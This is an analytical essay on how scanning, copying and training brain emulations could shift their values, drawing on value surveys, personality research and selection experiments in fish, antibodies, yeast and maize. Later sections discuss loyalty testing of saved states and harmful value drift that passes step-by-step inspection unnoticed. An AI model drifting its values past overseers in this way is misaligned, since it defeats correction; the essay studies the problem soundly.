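The updating rule multiplies a clan's share by its relative growth, so a share of zero stays at zero. For most organisms, an extinct variant is lost for good, and every extinction can shrink the range of averages that later selection can reach. In the four-clan example, clan A makes up about one in 9,000 copies after fifty rounds. In a population of ten thousand workers, that is about one copy, which a single bankruptcy could remove. Without A, the highest possible average for leisure would drop from 8 to 6.

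If someone keeps the saved file made from clan A's template, the clan can return even after all its members have vanished from the economy. The limits on average values therefore depend on all the clans that could be run, not just those running now. Competition over who runs can't narrow these limits unless someone also deletes the files or loses the means to run them.

A clan can also recover faster from a stored file than from its few surviving copies. If conditions reversed after fifty rounds, so that clan A grew by a factor of 1.20 a round and clan D only replaced itself, A would need another fifty rounds to catch up, because D would outnumber it by about 9,100 to 1. An owner with A's file and enough hardware could start a million copies in a single round.

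An investor would restart a lost clan only if its members could earn enough to cover the cost of running them, and a template scanned long ago would lack the skills that working clans had learned since. A government or charity might restart one for other reasons, such as restoring an outlook it missed. Either would need the legal right to use the file, and at the low wages in Hanson's scenario, supporting many workers who could not compete would be expensive. A library of saved states therefore makes it possible to reverse a shift in values, but doing so would mean accepting the losing clans' lower output.

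## How much people's values differ and how closely they go with productivity

The calculations so far measured values in standard deviations and assumed a correlation of 0.2 between a value and output. Surveys of ordinary people can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. They cover the spread of values well, and also personality and job performance, but they seldom cover values and output together.

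### How psychologists score values

The most widely used scheme for classifying values comes from *Basic Human Values*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He treats values as the criteria people use to judge actions, events and each other, and he identifies ten that people in all cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature).

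The Schwartz Value Survey lists several dozen items and asks people to rate each as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). A later version, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, describes people who care about different things, such as being rich, and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their scores. The adjusted scores measure priorities, so one can rise only if others fall. If selection raised the average score for achievement by 0.9 points, the scores for the other nine values would have to fall by a combined total of roughly 0.9 points.

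The two questionnaires can show how much people differ over tradition or ambition, but neither includes a question about whether people would let someone copy them or delete a copy. Those attitudes matter most to Shulman and Hanson, and they remain largely unmeasured.

People's answers also change over time. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed 10,860 people over 11 years and compared the differences between people with the changes within each person. Lasting differences between people made up 45 per cent of the variance for hedonism and 59 per cent for conformity, and the other values fell in between. The rest came from changes in each person's answers, which include both real changes of mind and careless answering. A scan would capture whatever the person valued that day, including enthusiasms that would have faded within a year, but not the careless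 answers. The copied share of variance should therefore be between about half and one.

### Differences within and between countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, tested the common belief that culture determines values. Their data came from the Schwartz Value Survey (41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries), its portrait version (42,359 people in 19 European countries) and the World Values Survey (84,887 people in 62 countries). They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Only conformity seemed likely to be a value that members of a culture share and outsiders don't.

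*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on data from 82 countries, reports that individuals' values differ greatly, although most societies rank the ten basic values in a similar order on average.

Fischer and Schwartz also found that people nearly everywhere rate values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence highly. The more people agree about a value, the smaller its standard deviation, so a shift of one standard deviation is a smaller change. Suppose people rate loyalty to friends at 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and obedience at 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A shift of one standard deviation would then move obedience by 1.5 points but loyalty by only 0.5, and most people would probably still find a population familiar after that change in loyalty.

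A more recent analysis, *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025), covers many more topics. It uses answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries to calculate what share of the variance lies between countries. The share would be 100 per cent if countries differed but everyone within each country agreed. The last column of the table gives the spread that would remain if all the templates came from one typical country, as a fraction of the worldwide standard deviation.

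| Topic | Variance between countries | Spread left in a one-country pool |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 83% |
| Religion | 26% | 86% |
| Migration | 17% | 91% |
| Corruption | 17% | 91% |
| Economy | 13% | 93% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 95% |

On every question in the survey, answers varied at least as much within countries as between them. A thousand people scanned in one country would therefore have most of humanity's disagreements among them. Their average answers could still be far from the world's, especially on sex and religion.

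The ratio may have changed over time. Greenfield (2013) argues that cities, the internet and formal schooling make people within a country less alike and countries more alike. She thinks Fischer and Schwartz would probably not have obtained their result decades earlier. If she is right, a scan from a remote village today might add more variety to the pool than another scan from a large city, because the village has had less contact with these influences.

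Ralston, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Are societal-level values still relevant measures in the twenty-first century businessworld*, studied a group closer to the likely templates: 9,147 businesspeople in 39 societies. They used a computer to sort the respondents into ten clusters with similar answers about work values. If each society had its own work values, most of its members should have landed in the same cluster. In 38 of the societies, no cluster held more than 32 per cent of a society's respondents. The exception was Austria, where 85 per cent landed in a cluster that contained nobody from any other society. That looks more like a peculiarity of the Austrian sample than evidence that Austrian managers all think alike.

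Other groups of people also differ less than they seem to. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compared groups by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination on 22 variables, and the answers of any two groups overlapped by 93 per cent on average. If both groups' answers follow bell curves of equal width, a 93 per cent overlap means their averages are about 0.18 standard deviations apart. Choosing templates from one sex or one income group would usually shift the pool's values less than choosing them for an unusual individual trait.

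People with similar value scores can behave differently. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom which actions they associate with particular values, and found several meaningful differences between the countries. Two templates who both score 6 for helpfulness might therefore treat a stranger quite differently.

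### Personality and performance at work

Research on performance has focused on the "Big Five" personality traits: conscientiousness (being organised, reliable and persistent), extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress) and openness to new ideas and experiences. *Big five personality traits and performance* (Zell and Lesick, 2021) combined 54 meta-analyses covering 2,028 samples and 554,778 people.

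Conscientiousness had the strongest correlation with performance overall, at 0.19. Openness came next at 0.13, then neuroticism at −0.12, and extraversion and agreeableness at 0.10 each. The correlations varied greatly with the kind of performance. Conscientiousness correlated at 0.28 with academic results but 0.20 with job performance, while extraversion correlated at −0.01 with academic results and 0.14 with job performance. Selection might therefore not favour extraverts at all if demand were mostly for researchers, but it would if demand were mostly for salespeople.

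These correlations are small. Conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.20 with job performance, so it accounts for 4 per cent of the variation. A group of average conscientiousness has nearly as many people who do excellent work as a group slightly above average.

The symbol ρ conventionally marks correlations that researchers have corrected for measurement error. Suppose 80 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores and 50 per cent of the variance in supervisors' ratings reflect real differences. A true correlation of 0.20 would then appear in the raw data as 0.20 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.13. The calculations for emulations require the corrected figure. Some meta-analyses also correct for the effect of hiring. Firms have already rejected the weakest applicants, so people who hold the same job differ less than people in general, which makes the correlations among them smaller.

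According to PsyPost's *Synthesis of over 50 meta-analyses examines link between Big Five personality* (2022), Zell and Lesick caution that the correlations do not establish causes. Success might make people more conscientious, or a wealthy family might give them both good habits and good jobs. This matters less than usual for choosing templates, because if productive people are more conscientious, scanning them will produce a conscientious pool whatever the cause. The cause matters once the copies start work, because a habit that depended on a person's salary or family might not last in a copy that has neither.

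Conscientiousness is a trait and not quite a value, since someone can be tidy and punctual in pursuit of almost any goal. *Personal Values Across Cultures* (2022) reviews evidence that values and traits are related, which suggests a way to estimate a value's correlation with output indirectly. Suppose a value correlates at 0.4 with conscientiousness and is connected to output only through it. Since conscientiousness correlates at 0.2 with output, the value's correlation with output is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, and the thousand most productive people in the world would score only about 0.4 standard deviations above average on it. But a value could also affect output directly, for example by making someone willing to move for work. Correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 are compatible with almost any correlation between the value and output, so research on traits cannot replace direct measurement.

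Fewer studies measure directly how values relate to productivity. Ralston and colleagues say that research on values across cultures has mostly neglected how work values predict what happens at work. In their own data, employees' individual values were considerably better than their society's values at predicting how employees try to influence their superiors, but we can infer little from this about how much work they get done.

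### Testing Hanson's list of traits

Hanson infers personality from productivity. He expects emulations to be smart, gritty, mindful and extraverted, as well as conscientious, agreeable, calm, religious, married and early-rising, as described above. Four of these traits belong to the Big Five. If employers scanned the thousand most productive people alive, whose output would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the human mean, the measured correlations imply that those people would have the following averages.

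| Trait | Correlation with performance | Average of the pool, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 0.20 (jobs) | 1.07 |
| Calm | 0.15 (jobs) | 0.80 |
| Extraverted | 0.14 (jobs) | 0.75 |
| Agreeable | 0.10 (all performance) | 0.53 |

Hanson has the direction right in all four cases. The typical template would be more conscientious than about 86 per cent of living people, which is noticeable but far from Caplan's "robot-like" worker.

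Openness is a harder case for Hanson. Its correlation with performance is 0.13, so selection should make the pool more open than humanity by about 0.7 standard deviations. But Hanson also expects poverty to make emulations more like farmers, whom he describes as conventional and less interested in novelty, and this would work against selection. The 0.13 covers academic as well as job performance, so the correlation for jobs alone could be smaller.

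Religion is the least certain item on the list. Oesterheld, citing Hanson's book, notes that religious people seem to be more productive but less innovative, which leaves the overall effect unclear. The choice of country could also matter more than either tendency. Suppose a quarter of the variance in religiosity lies between countries, close to what Palikot and colleagues found, and that religiosity correlates at 0.05 with output among people of the same country. A firm scans the thousand most productive people in a country of 300 million that is one between-country standard deviation less religious than average. The country's average religiosity is 0.50 worldwide standard deviations below the human average, and selecting for productivity raises the group's average by only about 0.20. The group would be less religious than humanity even though religious people are more productive in every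 country.

Marriage is an odd trait to predict, because copying a person doesn't preserve it. When Hanson's contract lawyer is copied, her spouse stays with her and not with the copy. Employers could copy a person's wish to be married, and perhaps a talent for marriage, but if married people work well because they have someone at home, copying only one spouse would lose that advantage. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, though, so a couple on the same team might both be copied.

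Willingness to work long hours is more directly linked to output than personality is. *Relationship of Personality to Performance Motivation*, a meta-analysis of 150 correlations from 65 studies, found that motivation correlates at 0.24 with conscientiousness and −0.31 with neuroticism. These studies measured motivation by such things as setting goals and believing one can reach them, and a person who does both may still be unwilling to work long hours.

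The stronger argument that selection would favour workaholics is that weekly output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour. If hours vary between people by about 15 per cent and output per hour by about 40 per cent, and the two are unrelated, hours will correlate with weekly output at about 0.35. The thousand people with the highest weekly output would then average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in hours. This supports Hanson's prediction better than any personality survey, but the percentages are only illustrative, and hours measure behaviour, not values, since some of these people would work long hours out of fear or debt.

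Oesterheld lists other traits that might follow from productivity. Intelligent people tend to be more cooperative, patient and law-abiding, and more favourable to trade with foreigners, so employers who wanted intelligence would also get some of these attitudes. Workaholics are more often men, and Hanson suggests that most emulations might be male. If the sexes differ by the 0.18 standard deviations typical of groups in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, even an entirely male population would be only about 0.09 standard deviations from the human average on most questions. Age could matter too, since most emulations would have a subjective age of fifty or more, and people of that age support war less than the young do. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) describes age differences in Schwartz's values across 80,814 people.

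### Choosing the pool and competing within it

In Hanson's economy, investors choose whom to scan, and employers then choose whom to copy. These two choices can shift values by very different amounts, even if both depend only on output.

If a value correlates at 0.2 with output, scanning the thousand most productive people alive would shift the average for that value by 1.07 standard deviations, as calculated earlier. Giving all the work to the most productive clan would add only about 0.2 more.

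The second step is small because the members of the pool are nearly equal in output. The standard deviation of their output is only 0.18 on the human scale, and the correlation between the value and output falls from 0.2 in humanity to about 0.04 within the pool. An economist who studied only the thousand clans might conclude that the value had nothing to do with success, even though it helped determine who was in the pool.

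The percentage of people who hold a value can change a lot in the first step. The next table assumes that people hold a value if they score above some point on a bell curve.

| Share of humanity with the value | Share of the pool if ρ = 0.1 | Share if ρ = 0.2 | Share if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 23% | 41% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 10% | 0.03% |

An opinion held by 1% of people could therefore be held by 10% of the templates because of a correlation too weak to notice in daily life. If the people to scan were chosen at random, these opinions would all be about as common among the templates as in the population.

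The people in the pool would still differ widely in their values. At ρ = 0.2, about 96 per cent of the variance in the value remains after the best thousand are chosen. The lowest scorer among them would be expected to fall about 2.1 standard deviations below the human average, and the highest about 4.2 above it. The population's average could later end up anywhere between those two scores if something other than output decided which clans grew.

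Investors would also make mistakes in choosing whom to scan, because they can judge a person only by one career, and careers depend partly on luck, health and family. After the scan, employers can compare hundreds of copies. The table shows what happens if investors choose the thousand people with the most successful careers and competition then selects the most productive clan. It assumes that the value is linked to success only through real productivity.

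| Share of career success due to productivity | Shift from choosing the pool | Further shift if one clan wins |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.07 | 0.22 |
| Half | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| A fifth | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| None, as in a random pool | 0 | 0.65 |

If investors are good judges, most of the expected shift happens before anyone makes a copy. If careers are largely luck, competition among the clans causes more of it, and a government that wanted to limit the shift would need to watch the labour market as well as the scanning clinics. The total shift hardly changes until luck accounts for most of a career.

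Both steps have much larger effects when someone selects for a value directly. Suppose only the most risk-tolerant 0.1% of people would accept a destructive scan. Their risk tolerance would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the human mean, three times the shift that a correlation of 0.2 produces. Investors would have only eight million volunteers to choose from, so the best thousand would average 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in output instead of 5.3, assuming that risk tolerance and output are unrelated. The shift in a value with ρ = 0.2 would fall from 1.07 to 0.78.

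Competition inside the pool could also shift values far more than the table suggests if it rewarded a value directly. When a thousand clans are almost equally productive, the one whose members accept the lowest pay may win the work. If the pay they accepted depended mainly on how much they minded having little leisure, competition would pick the template who minded least, at roughly 3 standard deviations from the pool's average. Hanson's contract lawyer succeeds in this way. The personality research doesn't count against this example, because it measures how well people work, not how little pay they will accept.

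### Why the correlations may fail among the very best

All these figures come from extending a straight line far beyond the people anyone has studied. A random sample of humanity as large as Zell and Lesick's 554,778 people would include, on average, 0.07 people from the best one in eight million. The studies also compare people with others in similar jobs, often by asking a supervisor to rate them on a short scale. Such a scale can separate good accountants from bad ones, but a very good accountant and the best in the world would both get the top rating.

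The famous achievers in Hanson's comparison don't show who the best workers would be. Billionaires may owe much of their wealth to owning the right company at the right time, heads of state need the support of a party and voters, and athletes rely on physical abilities that would be of no use in a virtual office. A survey of their values would partly reflect an ambition for money, power or fame that a first-rate programmer might not share.

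Choosing the thousand most productive people depends only on how people rank, so the result would be the same whether the best programmer produced twice as much as the average one or a thousand times as much. The doubtful assumption is that the strength of a value keeps rising with rank at the same rate all the way to the top.

The relationship between the value and productivity might level off at high output. Perhaps more care can turn a careless person into a good worker but can't turn a good worker into a great one. If the relationship were linear up to 2 standard deviations above mean output and flat beyond that, the pool's average on the value would be 0.40 instead of 1.07. The relationship might also steepen, if work at the highest level demands an obsession that ordinary jobs do not. With a slope of 0.5 above the same point, the average would be about 2.1.

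Exceptional output might also depend on a rare gift unrelated to values. Suppose one person in a million has a gift that adds 6 standard deviations to output. About 8,000 people would have it, and nearly all of the thousand best workers in the world would be among them. Investors would then choose the top eighth of the gifted, and the value would rise by only about 0.33. A sample of 554,778 people would more likely than not include nobody with the gift, so its correlations would be the same as if the gift did not exist.

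A correlation of 0.2 in ordinary jobs is therefore compatible with a shift as small as a third of a standard deviation or as large as two standard deviations. Larger surveys of ordinary workers would not narrow this range. A survey of a hundred of the most productive people would, because chance would move their average by only about 0.1 standard deviations, but researchers would first have to identify them.

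## Whether copies, training and new scans add variants to the pool

The limits above assume that a template's values don't change after the scan. But workers learn, age and change their minds, so two copies started from the same file will differ a little within days. Later copies inherit a worker's changes only if the clan's owner makes them from that worker rather than from the original file. A clan can therefore behave like one of Johannsen's bean lines or like a population that evolves by itself, depending on which of the two the owner copies.

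### Copying the scan or copying the best worker

Suppose an employer runs a thousand copies of one template and wants workers who like work more. Liking for work is measured in standard deviations of the human population, with the template at zero. After a round of, say, ten subjective years, experience has spread the thousand workers over a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The employer picks the top 10 per cent. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 of the curve's standard deviations above its mean, so the chosen hundred average 0.5 × 1.755, or 0.88, population standard deviations above the template.

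An employer who restarts from the saved state loads the original file when these workers retire, so the new workers start at zero, even ten rounds later. An employer who instead copies the best current workers makes ten copies of each of the chosen hundred. These copies start at 0.88, experience scatters them again, and the next top tenth averages about 1.76. By the fourth round the top tenth averages 3.5, above the 3.24 expected of the best of a thousand random templates. By the eighth it averages 7.0, above the 6.4 expected of the most extreme person alive. The average would actually rise slightly faster, because the chosen workers also differ among themselves. The bound for a fixed pool no longer applies, because each round adds minds that nobody scanned.

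This example assumes selection for the value itself. If employers instead select for output, and the changes experience makes to output and to the value have a correlation of 0.2, the value moves by only 0.18 a round and would take 19 rounds to pass 3.24. That is 190 subjective years, or about ten weeks of calendar time for workers running a thousand times faster than humans.

A workforce restarted from its template still drifts somewhat from the template's values during each career, because everyone changes with age and an employer can still favour the keenest workers. But these changes are lost when the career ends, so the clan's values can shift no further than one person's could in a single career.

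Restarting also takes less training than it sounds. The employer can train a single copy from the original scan for ten years, save it, and make a million workers from the result. If each works for thirty years, the clan needs one year of training for every three million years of work. A clan of ten would need one year for every thirty. A large clan's loss from restarting is the exceptional worker whose ten years of training nobody can repeat exactly. Hanson's Overcoming Bias reply to Shulman describes a single intensely trained emulation whose copies fill a range of jobs. This fits either policy, depending on whether the next trainee starts from the scan or from the last trainee.

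### Whether the changes build up

A steady gain of 0.88 a round requires old changes to last as new ones are added. People might instead drift back towards their own usual level, as someone's mood does after a good week. The table shows the chosen workers' average if only part of the accumulated change survives each round.

| Share of earlier change that survives a round | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventual limit |
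|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9 | 4.4 | 17.6 | None |
| 90% | 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If half of the change survives each round, selection within a clan shifts values less than choosing the best of a hundred random templates would, but if nine tenths survives, it can push values outside the human range.

In the Dutch survey of adults' values, the changes within each person over 11 years had a standard deviation of about 0.64 to 0.74. Some of that came from careless answering, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for a decade of work. But we can't tell from these figures whether the changes accumulated or people's answers fluctuated around a fixed level.

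Longer studies could show whether changes accumulate or people return to a personal level. If each decade adds an independent and lasting change of 0.5, the correlation between a person's first score and later ones should keep falling, from 0.89 after one decade to 0.71 after four. Sixty-year-olds would also vary about 1.4 times as much as twenty-year-olds. If people return to a personal level, the correlation should fall at first and then level off. Even the best such study would cover only a few rounds, because people don't live long enough to have twenty careers in a row.

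Ageing may stop the process before any limit in the table does. A worker copied from the latest state inherits its predecessor's age as well as its skills, and Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible within a few subjective centuries. Twenty rounds of ten years add two centuries to a worker's age. At 0.88 a round, the average could still leave the human range in that time. At 0.18 a round, it would have moved by about 3.5 before the employer had to go back to a younger state.

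### Fish with the same genes

Biologists have measured how far animals with identical starting points diverge, using the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) took twelve newborns from each of eight broods. They isolated four from birth, four after a week together and four after four weeks together. At seven weeks they put each fish in a round tank and recorded how far it swam in five minutes, repeating the test four times.

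Lasting differences between individuals accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the 94 cloned fish that survived to the tests. The clones varied about as much as a related species that reproduces sexually. Fish raised in isolation differed from each other as much as those raised in company, which is weak evidence against Hanson's guess that members of a large clan would try to be unlike each other. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* cites similar findings in fruit flies, mice and aphids.

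For *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues isolated 26 clonal mollies on the day of birth and photographed each one every three seconds, eleven hours a day, for ten weeks. On the first day, differences between individuals already made up 65 per cent of the variation in hourly swimming speed. The fish then diverged further in behaviour, and their behaviour in the first week predicted their behaviour in the tenth.

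Lasting changes would produce that widening. But genetically identical fish are born with different brains, while new copies of an emulation start with the same one, so the copies would lack the differences seen in the fish on day one. The fish were also growing up, and their behaviour became more predictable as they aged. Copies of a scanned child might therefore diverge more than copies of a fifty-year-old.

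A whole clan can also change in the same direction. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, raised 107 mollies with or without chemical traces of a predator in the water. The exposed fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to shelter, but they differed from one another as much as the unexposed fish did. Hardship might make every member of a clan more cautious without making them more alike. An employer who copied current workers instead of restarting from the scan would keep that caution, even without selecting for it.

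Differences between mothers explained 66 per cent of the variance in the fish's swimming speed but only 2 per cent in their use of the shelter. The mothers were clones raised in similar conditions, so something other than genes must have passed to their broods. Gallagher and colleagues suggest nutrients, hormones or chemical marks on the DNA. Because the mothers' influence varied so much between traits in a fish, it is risky to assume that a worker's politics, patience and ambition would all drift at the same speed.

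### Training many copies and keeping the best

To improve its workers, a clan of the kind Shulman calls a superorganism would put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of education and test the results. It would use the best performers to build the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Shulman thinks this could be worth more than running copies when they are freshest, because the improvements accumulate. Some methods would work on any emulation, while others would work only on the mind they were developed on. The more common the second kind is, the greater the advantage of a large clan that can experiment on itself.

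Copying only the single best copy selects more strongly than copying the top tenth. If experience still adds a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of a thousand copies is expected to be 1.62 above the average, and the best of a million 2.43 above it.

Building a generation from a single copy also shifts values that have nothing to do with the test. If the winner lost her faith or came to dislike strangers during training, every worker in the next generation will inherit that change. Each round adds a random step to such a value, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, but after sixteen rounds the clan would typically be about 2 standard deviations from where it began. If the clan copied its hundred best workers each time, most of these random changes would cancel within a round, and the typical distance after sixteen rounds would be only 0.2.

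Suppose a thousand clans each do this separately, starting with values as varied as humanity's. Their accidental changes would roughly cancel out in the population average. But the standard deviation between clans would grow from 1 to about 2.2, so competition between clans would act on a much wider range of values. Training within clans can thus replace the variation that competition between them uses up.

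Shulman expects clans to change some values on purpose. He imagines an emulation, A, who cares about copies made from her but not about other copies of her own ancestor. If A makes two copies, B and C, and cares about both equally, her values are best served when B and C also care about each other. She therefore has a reason to train them to do so, even though she has never felt that loyalty toward her ancestor's other copies. If the training works, the clan gains a value that its template lacked.

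For soldiers, police and treaty inspectors, Shulman proposes the opposite policy of frequent resets to a saved state. The clan would first examine that state exhaustively, including by staging situations to test its loyalty. A clan could combine the two policies by experimenting on some copies and filling its offices with copies of a saved version from those experiments. Its values would then change only when it adopted a new version, which would give people a chance to object. But the inspection would protect only the values it covered, and testers looking for disloyalty might not check whether the new version still cared about animals.

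Editing the emulation software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes would add variants more directly, but Shulman expects most such edits to impair the copy or make it mentally ill.

### Antibodies that improve on their starting point

In the immune system, selection can start with one type of cell and produce new variants of it. After clonal selection has multiplied the cells that fit an infection, some of them gather in clusters in the lymph nodes called germinal centres, where they divide quickly, mutate their antibody genes and compete again.

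DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, gave mice immune cells that all carried the same antibody, then immunised the mice with the protein that antibody binds. After 15 or 20 days they sequenced 8,744 cells from 119 germinal centres. They also measured how 4,145 possible single changes affected the antibody. In 117 of the 119 centres, the median cell bound the protein more tightly than the original had. By day 20 the typical improvement was tenfold. Because the pool started with a single type, sorting alone could not have moved the average.

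Most of the new variants were worse. About 36 per cent of the possible changes at least halved either the antibody's binding or the amount that reached the cell's surface, while fewer than 4 per cent at least doubled its binding. When DeWitt and colleagues simulated the same mutations without selection for binding, the median antibody was about five times weaker than the original. A clan that copied its latest workers without checking them might decline similarly, although nobody knows whether experience harms workers as often as mutation harms antibodies.

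The improvements also depended heavily on which mutations happened easily. How common a change became was much more strongly correlated with how readily it arose (a rank correlation of 0.67) than with its effect on binding (0.22). Of 104 changes that improved binding by at least two and a half times, 64 required more than one mutation at the same spot, and fewer than 2 per cent of the cells had any of them. The best antibodies still lacked them after ten weeks of mutation. If clans work similarly, the attitudes that office life often produces could spread further than rarer attitudes that employers would prefer. Shulman's trainers would have an advantage over this process because they can choose a course of training instead of relying on whichever changes happen to arise.

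Selection among the antibody-producing cells weakened before useful variants ran out. A cell line that bound ten times as tightly as its competitors roughly doubled in size relative to them each day. The advantage of tighter binding began to level off once antibodies bound about a hundred times as tightly as the original, and it disappeared at about a thousand times. Employers might likewise pay for more diligence only until it stopped benefiting them. The gain of 0.88 a round would then stop even if experience kept producing more diligent workers.

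Cells in germinal centres also switch between mutating their antibody genes and copying them unchanged. On average, they gain about one mutation per 1,000 DNA bases in each division. After ten rounds of division at that rate, only about 18 of a cell's 1,024 descendants would still have an unchanged copy of one of its two antibody genes. Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025), in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, examined 12 germinal centres, each taken over by the descendants of a single cell. On average, 32 per cent of the cells sampled still had the founder's version of the gene. When the researchers forced cells to divide rapidly, mutation stopped for about two days and then resumed.

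Pae and colleagues conclude from a study of mice that cells put off mutating while they multiply without being tested, which protects a good antibody from random damage. The same schedule would suit a clan, which could fill a million jobs from one saved state, let a small group go on learning, and adopt a new state only after testing it. The clan would still evolve, even though most of its workers would start their jobs as exact copies.

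### Combining improvements from different copies

When several copies improve in different ways, a clan may have to choose between them. The same problem arises in yeast that reproduces without sex. *Distinguishing mutants that resist drugs via different mechanisms by examining fitness tradeoffs* describes twelve experiments that each began with about 300,000 yeast lineages. The lineages were genetically identical except for a short DNA tag, or barcode, unique to each one, which let researchers track its share of the population. The yeast grew in various doses of two drugs, and hundreds of lineages acquired helpful mutations.

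These mutations cannot move from one lineage into another. *An improved algorithm for inferring mutational parameters from bar-seq evolution experiments* explains that they compete instead, which biologists call clonal interference. If one cell gains a mutation worth 3 per cent and another gains one worth 5 per cent, the second lineage tends to displace the first, and the smaller improvement is lost unless it arises again. A 2018 *Meeting Report* on yeast research describes less fit lineages that take the lead after a strong mutation. Similarly, a template who ranked second at the scan might win after a lucky round of training, and that person's values would spread instead.

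Hanson made a related point against Shulman when he doubted that anyone could easily merge copies who had adapted to different jobs. Unlike yeast, emulations can teach each other. A lawyer who finds a better way to draft contracts can write it down for the rest of her clan, but a copy who has become more patient may have no method to pass on. Skills could therefore spread between copies, while changes in temperament and values would still depend on which copy the clan multiplied.

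Maize shows how much difference combining variants can make. In 1896, breeders in Illinois began selecting one population for high and low protein and for high and low oil. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* reports the results after 100 generations.

| | Starting population | Selected for high | Selected for low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

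The high lines went far beyond the range they started with, and according to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* the breeders added no outside plants. This is compatible with the limits on a fixed pool because maize reproduces sexually, so each generation combines existing gene variants in new ways. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the gap between the high-oil and low-oil lines, and that none accounted for more than 2 per cent of it.

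Suppose a plant's oil content depends on fifty genes, and each plant has an even chance of carrying the high version of each. The average plant has 25 high versions, and the best of a thousand has about 36. A breeder who could only clone plants would stop at 36, but one who crosses them can eventually collect all fifty in one plant, a combination that chance alone would produce about once in a quadrillion plants. Templates can be copied but not crossed, so the Illinois lines are poor evidence that copying people would carry values beyond the human range.

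The low-oil and low-protein lines did stop changing. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that the low-oil line has almost no oil and the low-protein line has what is presumably the least protein a viable seed can have. But when breeders reversed selection after 48 generations, the low lines responded quickly, so they still had hidden variation. A clan that had copied only its latest workers would have no such variation unless it had kept its old files.

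New variation may have helped as well. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* describes flour beetles whose weight kept rising through 130 generations, and new mutations are the best explanation for why they kept varying. It also reports a case closer to copying, in which researchers started with canola plants whose two sets of chromosomes were identical, so there were no inherited differences to select among. After five generations of selection, the plants' rate of respiration had changed significantly, likely because of new heritable marks that affect how genes work without altering their sequence. Selection can therefore work from a uniform start, though Johannsen's selection within a line of beans had no such effect.

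### Losing values in small steps

Latest-state copying could remove something valuable without anyone deciding to give it up. Peter McCluskey discusses this kind of loss on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in response to Bostrom's mindless outsourcers. He imagines a series of trades, each giving up a millionth of the features he cares about in exchange for twice as much of all the others. Each trade looks excellent. But he might hand his navigation to a GPS device today and his blog writing to an AI tomorrow, and eventually it would be hard to say how much of him was left.

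McCluskey considers this harder to prevent than a single obvious loss, because each person has an incentive to take the next step. He takes a little comfort that someone with only one valued feature left has little selfish reason to trade it away, although the other 999,999 would already be gone.

He is still not very worried about the early stages. He expects an altered version of an existing emulation to be only slightly more efficient, which would give the fastest emulations plenty of time to react. Society might even wait until harmful variants made up 1 per cent of the population before suppressing them. A variant that grows 3 per cent faster per round than everyone else takes about 155 rounds to get from 1 per cent of the population to half, while one that grows twice as fast takes seven.

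Slow growth helps only if people recognise the variant as harmful, which is difficult when it changes in small steps. An inspector who compares each version with the previous one may approve every change. McCluskey himself thinks detecting small violations would be unpleasantly hard, because an authority would need to inspect and understand almost any software. A saved scan would make the total change easier to detect. The clan could restart the original person, introduce her to her latest successor, and ask whether she recognised what it cared about. She might object to a total change that no inspector had noticed, though by then the successor's clan could depend on the income the change had brought.

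### Scanning more people

New scans add templates to the pool, but those templates are still human. If Hanson's era lasts only a year or two, everyone who could be scanned during it is already alive when it begins. New scans could therefore widen the pool towards the full range of variation among living people, while training could in principle take it beyond that range.

*What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculative essay about biological clones, describes a world where ordinary people are still born and sometimes found clans of their own. The essay calls this a ratchet because, in an economy with one kind of job, a newcomer can found a dominant clan only by beating the current winner, so the standard never falls.

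Newly scanned people would outperform everyone scanned before them less and less often. If firms scan people in random order, the 1,001st has one chance in 1,001 of being the most productive so far. Between the thousandth scan and the last of eight billion, only about sixteen people would set a new record on average. If investors had correctly picked the thousand most productive people at the start, nobody scanned later would set one. New scans therefore matter most when the first pool was badly chosen. Even then, newcomers would have to compete with clans that had been training for many subjective years.

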